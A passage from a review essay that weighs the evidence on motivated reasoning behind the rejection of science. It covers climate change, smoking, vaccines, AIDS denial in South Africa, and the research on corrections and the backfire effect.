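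Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, began with issues on which liberals and conservatives did not differ. In four experiments, attaching a liberal or conservative solution to an issue was enough to divide them. People played down a problem when its solution clashed with their politics and exaggerated it when the solution suited them. Existing disagreement cannot explain this. But Kafka and colleagues studied how important and worrying people found an issue, and how much priority they thought it deserved. A person can accept every fact about a problem and still sensibly give it less priority if the only remedy on offer seems harmful.

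In practice, dislike of a remedy is hard to separate from loyalty to a party. A Republican may dislike a carbon tax because it is a tax or because Democrats want it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Democrats and Republicans, both ordinary citizens and politicians, support climate policies that come from their own party. They also found that most Republicans in 2014 and 2016 believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats did. Many Republicans evidently opposed Democratic policies without denying the problem.

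### Loyalty to a group

Some researchers attribute climate change denial to group identity with little qualification. *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather* (Bayes, Druckman and Molden, 2026) says that polarisation over climate change emerges from motivated reasoning, in which people put partisan positions ahead of accurate information. *Climate Change Denial as Identity Defence* (Ebrahimi, 2025) goes further and argues that neuroscience shows that denial protects identity. It cites scans in which statements such as "climate change is real" activate brain regions involved in thinking about oneself.

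The scans are weak evidence for this. A climatologist who has spent thirty years measuring glaciers probably sees her belief in climate change as part of who she is, and the same brain regions might well become active when she reads the statement. That wouldn't mean she believes it because she wants to. Ebrahimi's article contains no new data, and the studies of denial he relies on are largely correlational.

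Hart and Nisbet's *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (2012) reports an experiment with 240 adults, some of whom read invented news stories about how climate change might harm the health of people living nearby or far away. The stories increased the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans over policies to limit climate change. Republicans who read about distant victims supported such policies less than Republicans who read no story. Hart and Nisbet argued that this happened because people judge a message partly by whether they identify with the victims in it.

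But they measured support for policies, and a Republican could become less supportive without changing her mind about the science. If she had assumed that climate change would harm her town, and then read that most of the victims would be elsewhere, she might reasonably see less benefit to her town in paying to prevent it. A backlash also doesn't seem to be the usual response to climate messages. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that persuasiveness varied little between the parties.

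Bayes, Druckman and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *When and How Different Motives Can Drive Motivated Political Reasoning* (2020). In an experiment with a large, representative sample of Republicans, they made different motives prominent and then showed people different kinds of message about climate change. Which messages changed people's beliefs depended on which motive was prominent. They assigned the motives at random, so differences in prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the result.

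However, a prompt that stirs up a motive may also bring particular facts to mind, like the writing task in Kim's experiment on the Affordable Care Act. The result also concerns people whose motives researchers had just stirred up, so it does not show how often Republicans think about their place in the party when they read the news.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be Republicans, so experiments on identity have to use prompts of this kind or weak loyalties, such as loyalty to Team Spain. Two economists therefore studied a motive that is easier to create.

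### Excusing one's own conduct

A person who flies abroad four times a year may feel less guilty if he thinks that scientists still disagree about the cause of global warming. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested whether people deny climate science for this reason. It was a registered report, which means that a journal agreed to publish it based on the plan, before the researchers collected any data, so a disappointing result would not have prevented publication.

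The study recruited 4,000 American adults who matched the population in age, sex, income, region and education, and randomly assigned them to five groups of about 800. People in one group learned that $20 was going to an organisation that fights climate change, and that they could take the money for themselves. People in a comparison group could only divide $20 between two such organisations, so the experiment gave them no new selfish choice to justify.

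The researchers then unexpectedly asked everyone in these two groups to guess how many climate scientists in every 100 doubt that humans are mainly responsible for recent global warming. They checked the guesses against a real survey of scientists and paid up to $4 for accuracy. If people who are tempted to take the money need an excuse, they should guess that more scientists have doubts.

Two other groups faced the same choices about the $20 and then chose one of two short videos, knowing they would have to watch it. One video followed the science, while the other played down climate change and disputed the consensus. If motivated reasoning were at work, the people who could keep the money should have chosen the slanted video more often.

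| | Could keep the $20 | Could not keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess of how many scientists in 100 have doubts | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Share who chose the slanted video | 49.7% | 51.5% |

Both differences were in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and neither was statistically significant. People on lower incomes, for whom $20 should be more tempting, did not respond differently either.

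The fifth group saw the offer of the money and the choice of video on the same page. Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected more people to take the money if they knew in advance that they would have an excuse. About 44% did, compared with 41% of those who learned about the videos only afterwards. This difference could also easily be due to chance.

The researchers then looked for flaws that might have hidden an effect. About 41% of people in the first group took the money, so too little selfishness was not the problem. Participants also seemed to understand the questions, because their answers followed party lines in the usual way. In the comparison groups, Republicans' guesses of how many scientists in every 100 had doubts were 13 higher than Democrats' guesses, and 60% of Republicans chose the slanted video, compared with 39% of Democrats.

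The study was also large enough to rule out all but a small average effect. The margin of error for the guesses runs from 5.3 fewer doubting scientists to 0.8 more. If only the people who took the money needed an excuse, and nobody else's answer changed, an average increase of 0.8 would mean each of them had added about two scientists to their guess.

People who left the money alone may also have changed their answers, since someone who has just given up $20 for the climate might like to think that the cause is sound. In an unplanned analysis, Stoetzer and Zimmermann found that the median guess was 5 scientists lower among people who could have kept the money. This may mean that some people who gave up the money became more confident in the consensus, which would be motivated reasoning in favour of climate science.

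The experiment varied self-interest but not identity. In the University of Bonn's *Why Are People Climate Change Deniers* (2024), Zimmermann cautioned that denial may still be part of some groups' political identity and said the data contained some indications of this. Those indications are slight. When they could take the money, Democrats' guesses of the number of doubting scientists were 4.5 higher and Republicans' were 3.3 lower, but neither difference was clearly more than chance. The large gap between the parties in the comparison groups is what one would expect if Republicans and Democrats had heard different things about climate scientists.

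Self-interest outside the laboratory can also be much stronger. Only one participant in ten received an extra payment, and in the groups that guessed about scientists, the payment was equally likely to depend on the guess or on the $20 decision. The chance to take the $20 was therefore worth about one dollar on average. A coal miner whose job is at stake, or a family that has just bought a large car, has far more to justify. People in the comparison group also had cars and took flights, so the experiment could detect only the effect of adding one more small reason for an excuse to those they already had.

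People can also excuse harming the climate without denying the consensus. A person who keeps the money can tell himself that he needs it, or that $20 will make no difference to the climate. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that many people may think it acceptable to harm the climate, in which case they need no excuse. That would help explain why the 2016 meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.17 between belief in climate change and environmentally friendly behaviour in private life. If people can accept the science and carry on as before, they have little reason to deny it to justify their behaviour.

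### Claims that people have met before

People can also accept sceptical claims that they have no apparent wish to believe. Psychologists have known since 1977 that a statement seems truer when people have seen it before. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with claims that contradict a person's own views.

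Participants in two experiments saw a series of claims for eight seconds each. Some were typical of climate scientists, some of climate sceptics, and the rest were about the weather. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, participants rated a longer list of claims, half of which they had already seen, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The main analysis included only people who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

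| Type of claim | New claims | Claims seen once before |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' claims, first experiment | 3.57 | 4.32 |
| Sceptics' claims, first experiment | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| Scientists' claims, second experiment | 3.70 | 4.56 |
| Sceptics' claims, second experiment | 3.18 | 3.78 |

In the second experiment, seeing sceptical claims once before raised their ratings from just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5 to just above it. Ratings also rose for claims that participants themselves identified as typical of sceptics, but stayed below the midpoint. Even the 36 people who were most alarmed about climate change rated familiar sceptical claims about half a point higher than new ones.

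These participants found scientists' claims more believable than sceptical ones, but repetition made the sceptical claims more believable too. Either directional goals or prior beliefs could explain the first result, but neither explains the second. If directional goals alone decided what people accept, the participants would have dismissed a sceptical claim however often they saw it. Seeing a sentence a second time is also hardly evidence that it is true, so Bayes' rule doesn't justify the change in belief.

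The experiments do not rule out that motives weaken the effect of repetition. In both experiments, repetition raised ratings of scientists' claims slightly more than ratings of sceptics' claims. These differences could be due to chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a real one. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that sceptical claims mixed in with scientific ones may not have felt very threatening. A half-point change in ratings after 15 minutes is much smaller than a shift to denial, and the samples included too few sceptics to show whether repetition would raise their ratings of scientists' claims.

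## Denial of evidence about vaccines, smoking and AIDS

The tractor dealer loses almost nothing if she is wrong about global warming, but a smoker who wrongly decides that cigarettes are safe may die of lung cancer. Kahan's argument about political beliefs suggests that people are biased mainly when their mistakes do them little harm. If so, they should be less biased when their own health or their child's is at stake. But health also gives people stronger wishes. Few people want anything to be true about the climate as much as the smoker wants to go on smoking without fear.

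### Smokers before and after quitting

Some smokers in Kassarjian and Cohen's 1965 study doubted the Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. Their smoking may have caused their doubt, or the reverse.

Other early results were mixed. Feather found in *Cognitive dissonance, sensitivity, and evaluation* that smokers were more interested than nonsmokers in information about smoking and lung cancer, and no more likely to reject evidence of harm. *Smoking*, a panel study, tracked people's beliefs two, four and twelve weeks after the Surgeon General's report. It found some of the expected differences between nonsmokers, continuing smokers and people who had stopped and started again, but smokers did not seem to defend their habit by exaggerating how much they enjoyed it.

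In *Cognitive dissonance in tobacco smokers* (1991), a survey of 186 people, smokers knew as many facts about the effects of smoking as nonsmokers and ex-smokers did, so ignorance does not explain much here. Smokers rated their own risk of lung cancer higher than the other two groups rated theirs, but lower than the average Australian smoker's. A woman who smokes three cigarettes a day may be right that her risk is below that average, but smokers as a group cannot all together be safer than the average smoker. Unless the survey happened to reach unusually light smokers, they were too optimistic. They may have believed what they wanted to believe, or they may have known more about their own precautions than about other people's.

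Following the same people as they quit and relapse better shows whether the habit or the doubt comes first. *Relapse and risk perception among members of a smoking cessation clinic* (1991) measured members' beliefs three times during the programme and again six months later. By then, each group's beliefs had shifted to favour its current behaviour. Those who had gone back to smoking thought it less dangerous than before, while those who had stayed off cigarettes gave a lower estimate of their chance of getting illnesses such as emphysema if they did not smoke.

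Gibbons and colleagues found the same decline in perceived danger among people who relapsed, but it was statistically clear only in those with high self-esteem. Relapsers who came to see smoking as less dangerous also tended to keep their good opinion of themselves. This fits the idea that a threat to self-image triggers motivated reasoning, since people who think of themselves as sensible have more to explain when they start smoking again.

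The largest changes are in beliefs that have little to do with science. Between 2002 and 2004, interviewers telephoned the same smokers in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia in three successive surveys. About 170 of them had quit by the second survey and were still not smoking at the third. Another 105 or so had quit by the second survey and relapsed by the third. Their average agreement with two kinds of statement changed as follows, on a five-point scale:

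| Kind of statement | Group | First to second survey | Second to third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking has benefits | Stayed off cigarettes | −0.62 | −0.17 |
| Smoking has benefits | Relapsed | −0.56 | +0.43 |
| The danger is small | Stayed off cigarettes | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| The danger is small | Relapsed | −0.18 | +0.08 |

Smokers who quit and then relapsed gave up beliefs such as "smoking helps you concentrate" when they quit, and largely returned to them when they started again. Some of them may just have been reporting their experience, because a smoker who has gone a day without nicotine probably does concentrate better after a cigarette.

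Only the second kind of belief, such as the claim that the medical evidence is exaggerated, amounts to rejecting science. These beliefs changed much less, and their rise of 0.08 after relapse could easily be chance. A second set of interviews, which ran until early 2006, showed a clear rise, from 2.34 to 2.56. Kunda would have predicted the difference between the two kinds of belief, because decades of health warnings make it hard to justify the belief that cigarettes are harmless, while a smoker's claim that smoking calms him down is hard to refute.

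People's beliefs while they were not smoking did not predict who would relapse, which suggests that the behaviour changed first and the beliefs followed. But the estimate is rough because it comes from fewer than 300 people. A one-point difference in belief about the danger could have raised or lowered the odds of staying off cigarettes by about a third.

*Smoking-related psychosocial beliefs and justifications among smokers in India* reports a similar pattern in a much poorer country. Of 1,112 smokers, 78 had quit about two years later. Belief in the benefits of smoking had fallen among those who quit, but had risen among smokers who had also taken up smokeless tobacco.

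Smokers' changing beliefs are therefore good evidence of a directional goal. A person learns almost nothing new about lung cancer by quitting for six months, so prior beliefs do not easily explain why the same person would see smoking as more dangerous after quitting and less dangerous after relapsing. But most smokers accept that smoking is dangerous. The wish to believe otherwise seems to make them play down the danger, and seldom leads them to reject the evidence outright. Many people keep smoking because they are addicted, even if they believe the Surgeon General's report.

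### Who worries about vaccines

A parent who refuses a vaccine has no comparable pleasure to protect. In *The Psychological Roots of Anti-Vaccination Attitudes*, Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018) looked for other reasons someone might want the evidence on vaccines to be wrong. In spring 2016 they surveyed 5,323 people in 24 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. They measured four possible attitude roots and compared them with concern about the safety and effectiveness of childhood vaccines.

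| Characteristic | Correlation with concern about vaccines | Samples with a clear link, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories | 0.33 | 25 |
| Reactance, or dislike of being told what to do | 0.24 | 22 |
| Disgust at blood and needles | 0.20 | 17 |
| Individualistic and hierarchical worldview | 0.19 | 20 |
| Conservative politics | 0.10 | no figure |
| Education | −0.01 | no figure |

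The conspiracy theories were about President Kennedy, Princess Diana, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a secret New World Order, not vaccines or health. Belief in them still accounted for between 17% and 27% of the variation in concern about vaccines in Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Across all the samples, it accounted for about 11%, and worldview for less than 4%. Education made no difference, which is hard to explain with a deficit model.

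People who score high on the scale do not always reject science. One question measured how concerned people were that a vaccine might not prevent the disease. No vaccine works every time, so a well-informed mother could reasonably be somewhat concerned. More than half the participants scored on the worried side of the midpoint. The average score was highest in the Philippines and China and lowest in Australia. Hornsey and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had refused a vaccine.

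Hornsey and colleagues describe all four characteristics as possible motives, but belief in conspiracies may work only as a prior belief. Jolley and Douglas (2014), in *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions*, concluded that such theories appear to put people off vaccination by making them feel powerless, mistrustful and unduly worried about the dangers. None of these effects requires a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Anxiety about vaccines could also lead to belief in conspiracies, as Hornsey and colleagues acknowledge, because a parent who becomes anxious after a child's bad reaction may come across conspiracy theories while reading about vaccines.

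Disgust is a better candidate for a directional goal. A person who dreads needles has a reason to hope she can do without a vaccine, even though her dread is not evidence about whether it is safe. She might also skip the appointment out of fear without rejecting any of the science.

Disgust seems to have only a small effect on whether people get vaccinated. *Disgust as an emotional driver of vaccine attitudes and uptake* found that it affected flu vaccination in two opposite ways. Disgust was associated with more negative attitudes to vaccines, which made people less likely to get the flu vaccine. Apart from this, it made them slightly more likely to get it, perhaps because disease also disgusts people. The strongest predictors of vaccination were barriers to getting the vaccine, including practical ones such as cost.

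Reactance raises a similar difficulty. Soveri, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Trait reactance as psychological motivation to reject vaccination*, treat it as a motive for refusing vaccines, and *The Psychology of COVID-19 Booster Hesitancy, Acceptance and Resistance in Australia* found that it was the largest psychological difference between people who accepted booster doses and people who resisted them. But resenting an order is a reason to disobey it, and only indirectly a reason to think the vaccine is dangerous. The fourth parent in the opening example, who accepted that the vaccine was safe but objected to the law, could have scored very high on reactance.

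Holford, Fasce and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement*, tested whether people's arguments against vaccines reveal their motives, as they would if libertarians talked about freedom but not about microchips. The study presented 1,250 people in Britain with arguments that reflected 11 different motives, or "roots". People who agreed with one kind of argument tended to agree with all of them. Overall agreement correlated at 0.59 with a conspiratorial outlook, but only at 0.24 with reactance, 0.20 with general distrust and 0.09 with general fearfulness.

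A person who accepts any argument for a conclusion may want it to be true, or may already believe it. Someone convinced that vaccines are dangerous would find most arguments against them plausible even without wanting them to be dangerous, an effect known as belief bias. Holford and colleagues' measure of fearfulness was also very general, and they suspect that it missed fears about medicine in particular.

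### Choosing not to look

Most experiments on motivated reasoning show people evidence and ask them to evaluate it. Outside the laboratory, people can choose not to look at evidence even when it is readily available. Psychologists call this deliberate ignorance.

Fuławka, Hertwig and Pachur (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, recorded whether people chose to look at information about vaccines when deciding whether to accept them. They recruited 1,200 American adults, of whom 365 described themselves as against COVID-19 vaccines, 373 as neutral and 462 as in favour. Each participant decided whether to accept each of eight real vaccines. The screen always showed the vaccine's brand, technology and country of origin, but participants had to move the cursor over labelled boxes to see its side effects, its benefits and the probability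 of each.

| | Against | Neutral | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made without opening any box | 18% | 9% | 7% |
| Decisions in which a participant read about a side effect but not its probability | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| Participants who refused all eight vaccines | 62% | 12% | 0.4% |

People who opposed the vaccines almost always refused them when they had read none of the information. Some people in favour also read none of it, and they were more likely to accept the vaccine than those in favour who had read part of it. Presumably they already trusted the vaccines and saw no need to check.

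Reading only part of the evidence also affected whether participants would accept a vaccine. Those who read that a vaccine could cause blood clots, but not that this was extremely rare, were much more likely to refuse it than those who read both facts. However, participants were more likely to accept a vaccine if they read that it could cause tiredness but not that this was common.

Fuławka and colleagues also built a model to estimate what the evidence contributed once people had seen it. In simplified form, it is:

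logit(probability of accepting) = personal bias + effect of the particular vaccine + value of the evidence

Suppose the evidence is worth 1.5 to two people and the vaccine's brand adds nothing. A neutral person with a bias of −0.5 has a total of 1, which gives a 73% chance of accepting the vaccine. An opponent with a bias of −4 has a total of −2.5, which gives a chance of about 8%. The evidence raised both totals by the same amount, but the opponent is still unlikely to accept.

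Most opponents had a bias about as overwhelming as the one in this invented example, and they seemed to disregard probabilities even after reading them. Neutral participants responded most to the evidence. However, both they and the supporters gave a very bad side effect about four times the weight of a very good benefit, and all three groups gave small risks too much weight. Much of the reluctance among neutral participants therefore looks like ordinary fear of harm, which supporters share.

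Despite their paper's title, Fuławka and colleagues caution that their results do not show that ignoring the evidence caused anyone to refuse a vaccine. A participant who had made up her mind before the study had no reason to open the boxes, so her decision to refuse could have led her to ignore the evidence. They did not ask participants why they had not looked, but they mention motivated reasoning and suspicion of medical services after racial discrimination as possible reasons. They doubt that participants skipped the information because they already knew it, since they ignored nearly as much about unfamiliar vaccines as about those approved in the United States.

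A parent who thinks the authorities approve everything would also leave the boxes closed, whatever she hoped was true. To show that people avoid evidence because they fear what they would learn, researchers would need to vary how unwelcome the evidence was likely to be while keeping its source the same.

Nearly 30% of the opponents said they would take the Indian vaccine made by Bharat Biotech. Whatever their reasons, these opponents must have objected to particular products or the people behind them, which fits badly with a general wish to believe that vaccines are harmful.

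### Politics in America, and parents in Shanghai

Conservatism was only weakly related to worry about vaccines in 2016. In the United States, Pew Research Center found in 2019 that 79% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats thought schools should require healthy children to be vaccinated. By late 2025 only about half of Republicans thought so, while Democrats' views had hardly changed. Gallup asked about vaccine safety rather than policy in 2024, and found that 31% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent.

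In those years, the pandemic set off political arguments over lockdowns, compulsory vaccination and the officials who recommended them, while Republicans did not become more afraid of needles and no discovery cast doubt on the measles vaccine. Doubting vaccines may have become a sign of loyalty, as doubting climate science had. Or Republicans may have concluded that health officials were wrong about COVID-19 and begun to trust them less about everything else, an explanation that requires no directional goal. The experiment by Maguire and colleagues is mild evidence for the second explanation, because Democrats and Republicans read tables of COVID-19 data about equally well.

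Personal stakes also seem to matter. Most adults who answer a poll have no child due for an injection, so a partisan answer has as little effect on their own lives as an opinion about the climate. Parents' behaviour has changed much less than Republicans' answers. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of American children starting school with the measles vaccine fell from about 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25. School rules partly explain why the fall was so small, but it is still enough to let measles spread where unvaccinated families live close together.

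Vaccine hesitancy occurs even in countries without competing political parties, such as China. *Complex interplay of science reasoning and vaccine hesitancy among parents in Shanghai* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2019 survey of 399 people, nearly all of them parents, at immunisation clinics. The median score was 33 on a hesitancy scale from 0 to 100. Neither education nor skill at scientific reasoning, measured with 11 true-or-false questions, predicted who was more hesitant. Parents who had moved to the city from rural areas scored about 5 points higher than locals.

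Zhang and colleagues did not establish why the migrants were more hesitant. They asked nothing about politics, so the survey cannot test whether group loyalty affects Chinese parents. It also covered only families who had come to a clinic, so it would have missed the firmest refusers. Still, migrants from the countryside have nothing obvious to gain by believing that a vaccine is unsafe. Unfamiliar doctors and less experience of the city's health service seem more likely explanations.

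### AIDS in South Africa

Thabo Mbeki, president of South Africa from 1999 to 2008, publicly questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. In 2000 he appointed an advisory panel that included both scientists who denied the link and specialists who had spent their careers studying it. His government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs, which suppress the virus and make a mother less likely to pass it to her baby. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to make one of these drugs, nevirapine, available in public hospitals.

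*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the government could feasibly have treated. It estimated that the delay in treatment caused more than 330,000 deaths and led to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. The economist Nicoli Nattrass instead used the Western Cape, a province that provided treatment in defiance of national policy, as her comparison. She estimated that about 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 were avoidable.

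Few of these people died because they had rejected the science themselves. Many wanted the drugs, and a patients' movement, the Treatment Action Campaign, brought the court case. Motivated reasoning may help explain Mbeki's doubts, but they were so deadly because he ran the government.

South African history also gave people grounds for suspicion. In 1901 officials in Cape Town used an outbreak of plague to justify forcing Black residents into a segregated camp outside the city. In the 1980s the apartheid government ran a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, and scientists later testified that it had looked for ways to make Black people infertile. The anthropologist Didier Fassin, in *When Bodies Remember* (2007), argued that South Africans' suspicions about AIDS make sense only against this background. Someone who knew this history could distrust official statements about disease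 among Black people without wanting any particular conclusion to be true.

But Nelson Mandela had the same history, including 27 years as a prisoner of the apartheid state, and he accepted the science and called publicly for treatment. Their shared past therefore cannot explain why he and Mbeki disagreed, but a psychological account might. In a 2001 lecture, Mbeki complained of people who saw Africans as promiscuous carriers of germs. If he thought that accepting the usual explanation of AIDS meant accepting that insult, he had a strong reason to want it to be false and to prefer one that blamed poverty. However, he had also read a good deal by scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and they may simply have persuaded him.

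Mbeki's treatment of two drugs is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning. In 1997, as deputy president, he championed Virodene, a supposed AIDS treatment developed in South Africa. The country's medicines regulator refused to allow trials because the active ingredient was an industrial solvent that can damage the liver. In 1999 he told parliament that AZT, an established antiretroviral made by a foreign company, was dangerously toxic. AZT does have serious side effects, so his objection was fair, but like the coffee drinker who complained about the sample of eighty patients, he applied it unevenly. He was still attacking the regulator for blocking Virodene in 1998, so if he had become more cautious about drugs by the time he criticised AZT, the change was recent.

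## What happens when people are given corrections

In July 2000, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that the evidence linking HIV to AIDS was clear, but Thabo Mbeki continued to doubt it. His doubt could have had many causes. Researchers can test the effect of evidence by giving the same evidence to randomly chosen people, withholding it from others, and comparing what the two groups believe afterwards.

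Trials of corrections seem to offer a simple test of why people reject scientific findings. If people reject a finding mainly because they want it to be false, a correction should do little to persuade those with the most to lose from accepting it, and might even make them more certain. A correction should work if they mainly lack information. For several years, many people thought the first prediction had been confirmed.

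### The backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the false belief it targets. They gave students invented news articles in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some students, chosen at random, read a version that also corrected the claim. In one article, President Bush implied that Iraq could have passed weapons to terrorists, and the correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons but hid or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

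In *Corrections research in Washington Post*, Nyhan quotes the newspaper's report that 34% of conservatives who read only the claim believed in the hidden weapons, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. But only about a quarter of the 130 students were right of centre, so each percentage is based on roughly 16 people.

The wording of the question may also have misled the researchers. A student who thought that troops had found the weapons should have disagreed that Iraq hid or destroyed them. If he then learned that nobody had found any, but still trusted the president, he would probably conclude that Iraq had hidden or destroyed them before troops could find them. His answer would change from "disagree" to "agree" because he had accepted part of the correction.

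The result also changed when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006. This time, according to *Processing political misinformation*, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. The researchers suggested this was because conservatives had come to care less about the war. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) says that only two of the five original experiments showed a backfire effect, but that journalists and other researchers often took the findings to mean that corrections generally do harm.

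A later trial on vaccines is harder to dismiss, because it used a nationally representative sample and concerned a decision about children's health. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, surveyed 1,759 American parents and contacted them again about twelve days later. Each parent then saw one of these, chosen at random:

- evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism;
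- a description of the three diseases;
- a mother's account of her baby's stay in hospital with measles;
- pictures of children with the diseases;
- a text about feeding birds, for comparison.

None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The evidence about autism weakened the belief that vaccines cause it, but among the third of parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, the share who said they would be very likely to vaccinate fell from 70% to 45%.

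The false belief became less common, so this was not a backfire effect in the strict sense. Nyhan and colleagues suspected that these parents had defended their dislike of vaccines by thinking of other objections, which would be motivated reasoning. But a page about vaccine safety could remind any worried parent of other objections she has heard, even if she has nothing to defend. Only about 117 of these parents read each text, so the size of the drop is uncertain, although chance is unlikely to explain it.

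The messages that did strengthen false beliefs contained no correction. Parents who saw the pictures of sick children became more likely to think vaccines cause autism, and those who read about the baby became more likely to expect serious side effects. The pictures gave parents no obvious reason to want vaccines to be dangerous. Nyhan and colleagues think these messages made parents more alert to danger in general. If so, messages can strengthen false beliefs in people who have no motive to hold them, and backfire would be weak evidence of motivated reasoning even if it were common.

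Corrections do not seem to backfire often. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 participants. They chose polarised issues, where backfire should be easiest to find, but no correction backfired. Poynter (2016) described an early version of the work, in which only one of 36 claims, about weapons in Iraq, showed backfire, and that result depended on the wording. Nyhan and Reifler then ran an experiment with Wood and Porter, in which correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, whichever candidate they supported.

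Some apparent backfire comes from unreliable questions. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) compared how often people seemed to backfire on different items with how consistently they answered those items when asked twice. Suppose a correction lowers belief by an average of 1 point on a ten-point scale. If the change in a person's answer also varies at random, with a typical error of 2 points, about 31% of people will seem to believe the claim more strongly afterwards. With a typical error of half a point, only about 2% will.

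Seetahul and Greitemeyer's study of violent video games is the best recent candidate for a real exception. In their first experiment, people who never played violent games had an estimated 22% chance of moving away from the message that the games increase aggression, compared with 81% for those who played the most. The measure was very noisy, since people's beliefs before and after reading correlated at only 0.11. But random error would push light and heavy players about equally in both directions, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. However, the questions asked how aggressive a "typical video game player" would become, so heavy players may have changed their answers to defend the reputation of people like themselves, even if their beliefs stayed the same.

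### How false beliefs last without backfire

In 2015, twelve years after the invasion, 42% of Americans still believed American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If corrections usually work, such beliefs should have died out. Nyhan now thinks that corrections backfire too rarely to explain why they persist, and that several more ordinary causes are responsible.

Corrections usually work only partly. People often keep relying on a false claim in their reasoning after learning that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes considerable evidence for it.

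The effects of corrections also fade. In April 2011 Barack Obama released his full birth certificate to answer the rumour that he was born outside the United States. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose immediately, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level. Few corrections are as conclusive as a birth certificate, but people who had heard the rumour for years kept hearing it.

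Most corrections never reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. If a correction makes its readers 20 points less confident in a claim, but only 3 in 100 believers read it, average confidence among believers falls by 0.6 points, which is too little for a poll to detect.

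A person can also accept a fact but keep her opinion by giving the fact little importance. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* calls this relative weighting, and suggests that people do it when a correction is hard to refute. For example, a voter might accept that unemployment rose under her party's president but blame it on a foreign crisis.

Motives could contribute to any of these. A smoker may avoid a leaflet about lung cancer because he dreads what it says, or forget it sooner because he wants to. But the same false beliefs could last just as long among people who had no preference and simply missed the correction.

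### Messages about climate change

The most common climate correction is a statement that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Many people underestimate this agreement. In *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, the most effective wording raised Americans' average estimate to 89%, still below the true figure of 97%.

Changing what people think scientists believe is easier than changing what they believe themselves. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment with 10,527 people. A message about the consensus made people's estimates of it more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations, but strengthened their own belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. This means that someone who read the message would have a more accurate estimate than someone who hadn't about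 63 times in 100, and a stronger belief in climate change about 52 or 53 times in 100. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

This gap could be a sign of motivated reasoning, if people accepted the figure and then found reasons to discount it. It could also mean that they distrust climate scientists, or that many already believed in climate change and could not become much more convinced. Some may have just repeated the number they had read.

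In the 27-country study, people with less trust in climate scientists and people on the political right responded more than others did, the opposite of what we would expect if those with the most to lose resisted hardest. They also began with less accurate estimates, so they had more to learn. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, information about the consensus made strong supporters of unregulated markets more sceptical, and *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* lists this result among reports of backfire. The 27-country study covered a far broader set of people, though they were volunteers recruited online.

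Two very large trials compared the consensus message with rival messages or tested other approaches. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes the broader one, in which nearly 250 researchers recruited more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The most effective of the 11 exercises for changing beliefs presented climate change as close to home and strengthened belief by about 2%. Most of the gains came from people who were not sceptics to begin with.

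Participants could also plant real trees by doing a tedious task on screen. None of the exercises made them plant more, and several made them plant fewer. One exercise required people to spend several minutes writing a letter to a future generation, which perhaps left them with less patience for the task.

The other trial is the registered megastudy by Voelkel and colleagues, in which 13,544 Americans read one of the 10 most-cited climate messages or a comparison text. Six messages changed more than one of the attitudes measured, by 1 to 4 percentage points. The message that most increased belief in climate change combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates. It raised belief by about 3 points, roughly a seventh of the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

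No message increased donations to environmental causes, and this one reduced them by about 4 points. Its readers may still have been sincere, since people can accept climate science and prefer to keep their money.

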